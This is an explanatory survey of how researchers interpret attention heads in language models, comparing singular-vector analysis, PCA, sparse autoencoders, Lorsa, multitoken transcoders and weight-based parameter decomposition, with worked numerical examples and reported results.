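The study covers ten models but examines singular vectors mainly in Llama 3.2-1B. In that model, words that strongly affect the answers, such as the names of famous people, tend to have larger dot products with the main reading directions. The head therefore tends to write more from these words into other tokens, given equal attention.

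Cho and colleagues also used a language model to explain the three strongest singular directions of every head. For each direction, they gave the model 16 passages that strongly activated it and had the model write a description. They then tested whether the description distinguished eight other activating passages from 20 random ones. They measured this with F1, which combines precision and recall, and random guessing gives an F1 of 0.143.

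In head 25 of layer 11, one OV direction responded to Christmas (score 0.93) and another to pumpkin spice and Halloween (0.96). The head attends from words such as "pumpkin" back to words such as "Halloween". If it then copies what it reads, later layers can tell a Halloween pumpkin from an ordinary vegetable. Setting one query-key singular value to zero weakened this attention, as predicted. This confirms part of the account of where the head attends, but not the description of what it moves.

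Cho and colleagues warn that high scores alone don't show that singular vectors are meaningful, since earlier work found plausible explanations even for random features. Many singular directions scored zero, and Cho and colleagues suggest that some of these have abstract functions that the words in the activating passages can't describe. They also acknowledge that one direction may have several meanings or share a feature with others.

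### When singular vectors should match features

There is no obvious reason for features to line up with singular vectors, which must be orthogonal to one another. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when the two line up in the query-key matrix. They trained a small network to store features as directions and to attend from one token to another when a specific pair of features was present.

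Suppose the head should respond only when feature $x_1$ is present at the receiving token and $y_1$ at the source token. They prove that the trained query-key matrix then has only one singular component, whose direction on the source side is proportional to

$$C^{-1}y_1, \qquad C = \sum_j y_j y_j^{\top},$$

where the sum covers all features at the source. The same formula with the features of the receiving token gives the other direction. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, $C$ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vectors match $x_1$ and $y_1$ exactly.

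If features overlap, the reading direction for one feature tilts away from the other features. For example, suppose the only two features are $y_1 = (1, 0)$ and $y_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives $(1, -0.75)$ as the reading direction for $y_1$, which is 37 degrees away from $y_1$ itself. Its dot product is 1 with $y_1$ and 0 with $y_2$, so it still detects only $y_1$. A singular vector can therefore respond to one feature without pointing in that feature's direction.

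With several pairs of features, alignment also requires the features to be nearly at right angles. They were in the small network because training moved the important features apart to reduce interference. The network had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and 40 of those features mattered to the head. All 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors. When the researchers fixed the features in an arrangement about as uneven as the most uneven one they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75.

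The theory implies that if singular vectors match features, only a few of them should account for a head's attention to a particular token. The researchers tested this in Pythia-160M and found that one to four were typically enough in the heads that identify indirect objects. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated on a few directions. Studies of value coordinates lack this control, which here favours the original axes. Some of the largest contributions came from the directions with the smallest singular values.

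Part of this argument carries over to the OV matrix. Suppose a head should write a vector $t$ in proportion to the strength of $y_1$ and ignore all other features. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best linear solution is

$$W_O W_V = t\,y_1^{\top}C^{-1}.$$

The reading direction is again proportional to $C^{-1}y_1$, and the writing direction is $t$. So an OV matrix with a single task should have a meaningful singular vector on each side.

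The case of several features carries over less easily to the OV matrix, because the vectors the head writes must also be at right angles to each other. The network in Franco and colleagues' experiments had no OV matrix, so they don't show whether training would produce such vectors. Another problem is that many heads copy, and a head that copies every name equally well has equal singular values for all the directions that names use. The SVD then finds the space the head copies but doesn't determine the axes within it.

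A similar control for OV matrices would be to split a head's contribution to an answer among its singular directions, then repeat the split after randomly rotating those directions. Merullo and colleagues come closest by comparing components within a head, but they don't seem to have tested rotated components.

### Where the decomposition can fail

Equal singular values are an extreme case of a more common problem. When two singular values are close, a tiny change in the weights can turn their singular vectors by a large angle. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1.01 and 1 turns its singular vectors by 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 3 and 1, the same change turns them by only 0.3 degrees.

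Critics of the 2022 study noted that many singular values in one of its heads looked close together, although the plot's scale made this hard to judge. When singular values are this close, the exact directions of their singular vectors are arbitrary, but the space they span is still well defined, so researchers can study it as a unit. If single directions in that space are still readable, the meaning probably belongs to the whole space.

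Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds and found that the writing directions changed very little, which is some evidence against this concern. However, fine-tuning starts from the same weights, so this doesn't show that a separate training run would produce the same directions.

Singular vectors also may not match features when the singular values are well separated. Suppose a head reads two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart and writes them along two perpendicular directions with equal strength. The singular values are 1.22 and 0.71, so the singular vectors are well defined. But one input singular vector lies along the sum of the two feature directions and the other along their difference, so neither represents a single feature.

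A head with 64 value dimensions also has at most 64 singular directions. Using both ends of each direction allows up to 128 meanings, but the two ends can't be active at once. Separating more features than this takes an overcomplete dictionary. In Franco and colleagues' small network, some features shared directions when more features mattered than the head had dimensions, but most singular vectors still lined up with features.

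The SVD also does not account for which inputs occur. A head may have a large singular value for a direction that ordinary text hardly uses, and a small one for a direction that determines the model's answer. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* therefore drops the singular values and compares the whole spaces that heads read from and write to. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between this measure and the composition score was 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top three per cent on either measure. The new measure also recovered the known connections for indirect object identification more clearly than the composition score did.

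Which directions are orthogonal depends on how we treat the learned scales of layer normalization. We can count them as part of $W_V$ or as part of the input, and the two choices generally give different singular vectors for the same model.

### Comparison with principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the inputs into account because it finds perpendicular directions from recorded vectors. If $C_x$ is the covariance matrix of a head's inputs, the covariance matrix of its value vectors is $W_V C_x W_V^{\top}$.

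Rotating value space rotates these components with it, but stretching value space can change which component comes first. Applying PCA to the vectors $W_O v_j$ avoids this. Their covariance matrix is

$$(W_O W_V)\,C_x\,(W_O W_V)^{\top}.$$

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the principal components of these vectors are exactly the writing directions of the SVD. The two methods differ only because real inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

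In the two-dimensional example, the stronger singular direction is (0.707, 0.707). If the two input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01, the first principal component of the head's outputs is (0.89, 0.45), close to the direction (2, 1) that the head writes when only the first input coordinate is active. If the inputs varied only along (0.707, −0.707), PCA would find only the weaker singular direction.

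Each principal component $p$ also has a matching reading direction, $(W_O W_V)^{\top}p$. These directions need not be orthogonal, but the projections of the recorded inputs onto them are uncorrelated. The directions may therefore suit features that overlap but occur independently.

The disadvantage of PCA is that its result depends on the texts. A common but uninteresting property can dominate the first component, while a rare feature hardly affects any component. Gentile and colleagues prefer weights to activations because a biased dataset can distort the description of a head. Like the SVD, PCA finds at most 64 directions for a head, and it can't uniquely determine directions with equal variances.

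*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses recorded activations and doesn't require directions to be orthogonal. It selects a small set of directions from the rows of the model's output matrix to explain as much of the variation in a head's outputs as possible. Each row belongs to a token, so every direction has a label. But the method can describe a head only in terms of tokens, and a signal such as "ignore the second name", which Merullo and colleagues found along a singular direction, may not correspond to any token.

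## Do learned dictionaries find readable features in value space?

A learned dictionary can have more than the 64 directions that singular vectors or principal components can give a head. Researchers who trained SAEs on attention layers could describe most of the features they found. But many of these features combine several heads, so no choice of axes within one head can make such a feature a single value coordinate.

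### Training on a whole layer's result vectors

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on several language models, including one for each layer of GPT-2 small. The method works as follows:

1. Record the result vectors of all 12 heads at one token, joined end to end into one vector $r$ with 768 entries.
2. Compute the strength of each feature $n$ as $f_n = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_n \cdot r + c_n)$. Most of these strengths should be zero.
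3. Rebuild the vector as $\hat r = b + \sum_n f_n d_n$, where every direction $d_n$ has length 1.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce $\|r - \hat r\|^2 + \lambda \sum_n f_n$. The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes active features.

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on the joined vector $r$, because a separate SAE for each head would miss features that the model represents as a combination of several heads' results. They expected to find the same features in the layer's output, $W_O r$, since it is a linear map of $r$, but that map adds the heads' results together. In $r$, each block of 64 entries belongs to one head, so they can cut a feature's direction $d_n$ into 12 slices, one per head, and use the length of each slice to estimate how strongly that head contributes to the feature.

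They can also trace an active feature back to earlier tokens. If $w_{n,h}$ is the slice of $w_n$ for head $h$, then at position $i$

$$w_n \cdot r_i = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{i,j}\,(w_{n,h} \cdot v^h_j).$$

So each feature has its own reading direction in every head's value space, and each term gives the contribution of one head and one source token.

The slice lengths depend partly on how the model stores its weights. If two heads write a feature equally, doubling one head's value matrix and halving its output matrix raises that head's share of the feature from a half to two thirds.

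### What the features respond to

Kissane and colleagues fed the rebuilt vectors back into the model and measured how much its prediction loss rose. On their scale, 100 per cent means the loss didn't rise, and 0 per cent means it rose as much as it would if the layer's output were set to zero. They also judged whether each of 30 random active features per layer had a recognizable meaning. The table shows some of the results, including those for GELU-2L, the two-layer model they studied first.

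| Model and layer | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L, layer 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

Across all layers of GPT-2 small, they judged 80 per cent of the features interpretable. The figures for single layers are rough. If 24 of 30 features are interpretable, for example, the true share could plausibly be between 61 and 92 per cent. They don't seem to have rated individual value coordinates in the same way, so we can't say how much more interpretable the features are.

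Three kinds of feature appeared in all the models. Some track the wider topic, such as pets, and others track the local context, such as a question that began with "Which". Induction features predict that a token will come next because it followed the current word earlier in the text. One of them is active on the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard, and it raises the score of "board". Kissane and colleagues checked a million tokens and found only 68 cases in which this feature should have been active according to a simple rule but wasn't. In most of these cases, "board" was an unlikely next word.

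In an informal early version of the work, the researchers found that a single head accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in this feature, mostly by attending to earlier "board" tokens. They also found 450 similar features for other tokens in the same layer. Replacing the head's output with its average switched off 443 of them. A head of ordinary size has far fewer than 443 value dimensions, so no set of axes for this head could give each feature its own coordinate.

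For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues then read the ten features to which that head contributes the largest share. They found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 per cent have several unrelated roles. The features of one such head, number 2 in layer 10, suggested that it copies digits and completes web addresses. To check this without the SAE, they removed each head in the layer in turn. Removing head 2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

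The dictionary also helped explain a signal that earlier work had left unexplained. When GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object, heads in layers 5 and 6 pass on information about the position of the repeated name. Three SAE features that mattered for the task responded to repeated names that had appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues therefore suspected that the signal depends only on the name's position relative to "and". They replaced both layers' outputs at the repeated name with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra filler text but the same order around "and". This preserved 93 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, relative to deleting the outputs. Outputs from sentences that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43 per cent.

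### Later dictionaries for attention

Later work has covered more layers and larger models. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes SAEs for the outputs of all 12 attention layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features each, and equally large transcoders for the MLP layers. Researchers can use both to trace a computation through the attention and MLP layers. Kissane and colleagues report that Rajamanoharan and others have trained attention SAEs on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

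Few studies compare attention features with MLP features on the same measure. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses words with several meanings to run the same test on SAEs for the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of a single layer. The features depend on which of the three the SAE was trained on. Kissane and colleagues knew of no induction features in earlier SAEs for MLP layers and suspected that only attention layers compute them.

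In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that attention features were readable but helped less than they had expected. They had added SAEs for attention outputs to a dictionary for MLP layers to trace how a model reaches its answers. The attention features often resembled features already in the MLP dictionary, or ones the researchers could have guessed from it.

### Why the coordinates don't matter to an SAE

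An SAE finds the same features after any rotation of its input. Suppose we replace every vector $r$ with $Qr$, where $Q$ is a rotation. If we also replace $w_n$, $d_n$ and $b$ with $Qw_n$, $Qd_n$ and $Qb$, then:

- every feature keeps its strength, because $Qw_n \cdot Qr = w_n \cdot r$
- the rebuilt vector becomes $Q\hat r$, so the error $\|Qr - Q\hat r\|^2$ equals $\|r - \hat r\|^2$
- the directions keep their length of 1

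Every SAE on the original vectors therefore has an equally good counterpart on the rotated vectors, with the same features. In practice, the coordinates can still slightly affect the result, because researchers usually train SAEs with Adam.

The SAE's preferred directions come from sparsity in the data. Suppose a feature points along (0.6, 0.8) and is present with strength 1. A dictionary that contains this direction can represent the feature with one active entry, for a penalty of $\lambda$. A dictionary that contains only the coordinate axes needs two, with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, for a penalty of $1.4\lambda$. Training therefore favours the feature's direction, however the space is rotated. If the vectors were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the data would favour no direction.

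McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that an SAE trained on the residual stream of one copy of Pythia-70m always did worse than predicting the average activation when applied to a copy from another training run. A single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, let the SAE reconstruct the second model's activations almost as well as an SAE trained on them. McCann also reports that the directions in the two models' dictionaries matched closely before any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the models, which should turn the dictionary directions along with the activations, so the result needs replication.

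Stretching value space unevenly changes what an SAE finds. If a feature at right angles to all the others has strength $a$ in the data, the best activation $f$ minimizes $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.75. If we shrink this direction of value space to a fifth and enlarge the matching part of $W_O$ fivefold, the model computes the same function, but the feature's strength falls to 0.2. This is below $\lambda/2 = 0.25$, so the feature's activation is now zero.

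The output matrix also stretches some directions more than others, so an SAE trained on $W_O r$ may keep somewhat different features from one trained on $r$, although Kissane and colleagues expected the two to agree. Training on $W_O r$ has the advantage that no edit to value space can affect the result.

### Units smaller than a head

An SAE describes a layer's output but takes the heads' attention patterns as given. Two other methods replace the heads with units that each move a single quantity.

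In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a substitute for a whole attention layer, called Lorsa. It is made of thousands of small heads, each of which reads along one direction of the residual stream and writes along one direction. For a 12-head layer of Pythia-160M, they train about 6,000 Lorsa heads, and only the 64 with the largest results at each token contribute to the output. For a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they train about 32,000 heads, of which 128 contribute at each token.

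A one-dimensional head has a definite axis if it has its own attention pattern. Lorsa heads don't quite meet this condition, because groups of 64 (128 in Llama) share their queries and keys to save parameters. He and colleagues point out that such a group is nearly the same as an ordinary head apart from the sparsity. The axes are still definite because the layer keeps only the largest results, and rotating the values within a group would change which ones are largest. So a Lorsa layer is in effect an attention layer with a privileged basis for its values.

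These coordinates are about as readable as SAE features. He et al. had a language model describe 100 Lorsa heads and 100 attention SAE features in each layer of Pythia-160M and scored the descriptions in two ways. Of the 24 comparisons, Lorsa did significantly better in six and worse in three, and the other 15 showed no clear difference. Both methods scored lower in deeper layers.

Some Lorsa heads have narrow functions. One responds to Apple and its products, and another links abbreviations to the words they stand for. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the end of the text. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Each head has a simple description, but a researcher has to read all three together to recover 36, the only number that fits them all.

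Jermyn and colleagues developed the other method, the multitoken transcoder, at Anthropic. It keeps the model's own attention patterns:

1. At each source token, an encoder turns the residual stream into feature activations, as in an SAE.
2. Each feature has a fixed weight for every head in the layer. The transcoder adds up the heads' attention patterns with these weights and uses the sum to move the feature to other tokens.
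3. At the receiving token, a decoder adds up the directions of the features that have arrived and predicts the layer's output.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found many readable features. One attends to items that break a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. When they trained the transcoder to predict the residual stream after the whole layer, including the MLP, many features attended only to the current token, as an MLP neuron does. Far fewer did when it was trained to predict only the attention output. They ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

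### Features that use several heads

Jermyn and colleagues also trained transcoders in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, these usually needed two to four times as many active features. Their features also looked worse and more often linked unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that models spread attention features over several heads.

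Single features show the same pattern. The feature for questions that begin with "Which" draws on at least three heads, and all of them read mainly from that word. A Lorsa head that predicts "you" by induction corresponds almost equally to two heads of Pythia-160M. He et al. estimate that about a quarter of their Lorsa heads combine several of the model's heads.

A value coordinate belongs to one head, so it can carry at most one head's share of a feature spread across several heads. Suppose three heads each contribute 0.4 to a feature that becomes active above 1. We could rotate each head's value space so that its share lies on a single coordinate. But we couldn't tell from a 0.4 on one head's coordinate whether the feature is active, because that also depends on the other two heads. We also can't move the three shares onto one coordinate, because the heads have different attention patterns.

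Luger and colleagues nevertheless write that they have no confirmed example in a real language model of a feature in superposition across heads. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together. The transcoder results don't provide one, because several heads may simply do similar work, in which case a dictionary that merges their contributions needs fewer features. Researchers studying the "Which" feature were unsure for this reason, since its heads attend in similar but not identical ways.

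The same caution applies to evidence from value vectors. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the joined value vectors of layer 4, one on those of layer 10, and one on both layers together. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. They consider this significant evidence for representations that span layers. But both layers compute their value vectors from the same residual stream, and much of what it contains at layer 4 is still there at layer 10. If every feature appeared in both sets of value vectors, the joint SAE would need exactly half as many active features, even if the heads in the two layers had unrelated functions.

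These are the only SAEs discussed here that work on value vectors before attention averages them. Jermyn and colleagues report the SAEs' sparsity and error but not how readable the features are.

### Splitting the weights of the value and output matrices

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weights instead of its activations. They work at the company Goodfire and used a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, which they call subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

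$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each subcomponent of a value matrix reads along one direction $V_c$ of the residual stream and writes along one direction $U_c$ in the joined value space of all heads. Each subcomponent of an output matrix reads from the joined result vector and writes to the residual stream.

A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the model needs at each token. Training rewards decompositions that need few subcomponents per token. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unneeded ones are weakened or removed in any combination, including those an adversarial search picks to change the output most. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use across the model, and an average token needed 205.

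The second of the four layers, which Braun and colleagues call layer 1, has 226 active subcomponents in its value matrix, 97 in its output matrix, 15 in its query matrix and 48 in its key matrix. The two MLP matrices have the other 462 of the layer's 848 active subcomponents. Attention and the MLP therefore have comparable numbers of active subcomponents (386 and 462), although the layer has 3,072 MLP neurons and only 768 value coordinates.

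Giving each active subcomponent of the value matrix its own coordinate may not be possible, even though there are fewer active subcomponents (226) than value coordinates. Most of them have weight in several heads, and each head has only 128 value dimensions. If all 226 write to the same head, their directions must overlap there.

Many value subcomponents have clear descriptions. One responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", another to commas and semicolons, and a third to words about time, such as "December". One subcomponent of the output matrix responds to the titles and introductions of scientific papers. After "The princess lost", a value subcomponent in the last layer reads information about women at "princess", and an output subcomponent uses it to raise the score of "her". Removing the output subcomponent made "his" the top prediction. This is good evidence that a direction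 that isn't a value coordinate can have a meaning the model uses.

The subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features from MLP layers on an automated test of how well a unit's examples fit together. Braun and colleagues got this result only after excluding examples in which a subcomponent was only slightly important. The score is for subcomponents in general, not for those of value matrices in particular.

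The methods differ in how much they depend on the basis of value space. The table shows how the edits from the symmetry proof affect each one.

| Method | What it works from | Effect of rotating a head's value space | Effect of stretching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on result vectors | result vectors | none | can change the features |
| SAE on layer outputs | layer outputs | none | none |
| Lorsa | layer inputs and outputs | none | none |
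| Multitoken transcoder | layer inputs, outputs and attention patterns | none | none |
| Parameter decomposition | weights and model predictions | none | slight, through the penalty on $\Delta$ |

In parameter decomposition, we can replace each $U_c$ in the value matrix with $MU_c$ and each $V_c$ in the output matrix with $(M^{-1})^{\top}V_c$. Removing any subcomponent still has the same effect on the model. Only the penalty that keeps $\Delta$ small depends on lengths in value space.

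### Why heads are harder to visualize than neurons

For an MLP layer, researchers can train a transcoder with the same architecture as the layer, in which each unit reads along one direction and writes along one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to do the same for attention. They expect the right unit to look much like a head, but it may need many dimensions to determine where it attends or to carry the information it moves. They doubt that sums of heads with one query-key dimension and one value dimension can reproduce every real head. Lorsa also became clearly worse when He and colleagues gave its queries and keys fewer dimensions.

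In some heads, most of the complexity lies in the attention pattern. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that is active in rhyming poems. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". Its query and key match an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The value and output matrices copy the line break, as they would in a head that matches identical words. Reading this head's value coordinates would show what it copies, but not that it uses rhyme to choose where to attend.

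The tokens a head reads can also be misleading. Another head usually attends from a country to a place that doesn't belong to it. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that wrongly listed a foreign city among a country's own cities, and in 98 per cent of them the head attended most from the country to the foreign city. In ordinary text, the head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian organization. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

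The same problem would affect anyone who labels value coordinates by listing the tokens on which they are large. That "a" might strongly activate a coordinate for African countries, and the coordinate would look polysemantic even though it has one meaning. An MLP neuron in a later layer can look polysemantic for the same reason, but with a head, a researcher also has to know the hidden contents of a second position.

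### Reconstruction errors and features made by the method

A dictionary that leaves out part of the activations may leave out something important. Recovering 87 per cent of the loss can overstate a dictionary's quality, because the scale starts from deleting the layer's entire output, which can do a lot of damage. A stricter measure is the share of the original training compute that would produce a model with the same loss. Braun and colleagues cite a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 that, when it replaced one layer, made the model only as good as GPT-4 would have been after 10 per cent of its training compute.

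The paper's own decomposition reaches 82 per cent with all subcomponents switched on, but only 8 to 27 per cent when those that a token supposedly doesn't need are weakened or removed. The decomposition covers every layer at once, so the comparison with the SAE somewhat understates how well it does.

Small circuits can also look more complete than they are. In the "princess" example, six subcomponents were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model's 0.586. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversarial search partly switched on other subcomponents, so the six are only part of the mechanism. A circuit with 150 subcomponents kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of search.

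Some features may reflect the method more than the model. As a dictionary grows, it often replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A large enough dictionary could store one feature for every training example and rebuild the activations perfectly without explaining anything. Braun and colleagues gave their method between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, and the number in use hardly changed. They argue that the removal tests prevent splitting, because narrow copies of the same mechanism would add up to the wrong output whenever the search switched several of them on.

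Learned dictionaries are especially prone to splitting the behaviour of copying heads. SAEs, Lorsa and multitoken transcoders all describe what attention writes with one-dimensional features, so they need many features to describe a head that copies any token it attends to. The hundreds of induction features in GELU-2L, for "board" and other words, may be an example. Luger and colleagues think it might be better to treat such behaviours as single multidimensional features.

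It isn't clear how many dimensions such a feature should have. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that use the same heads in the same proportions, since these share an attention pattern and differ only in what they move. The groups ranged from small to large without a gap, though the researchers had expected many small groups for simple associations between words and a few large ones for copying. An SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers gave much the same result.
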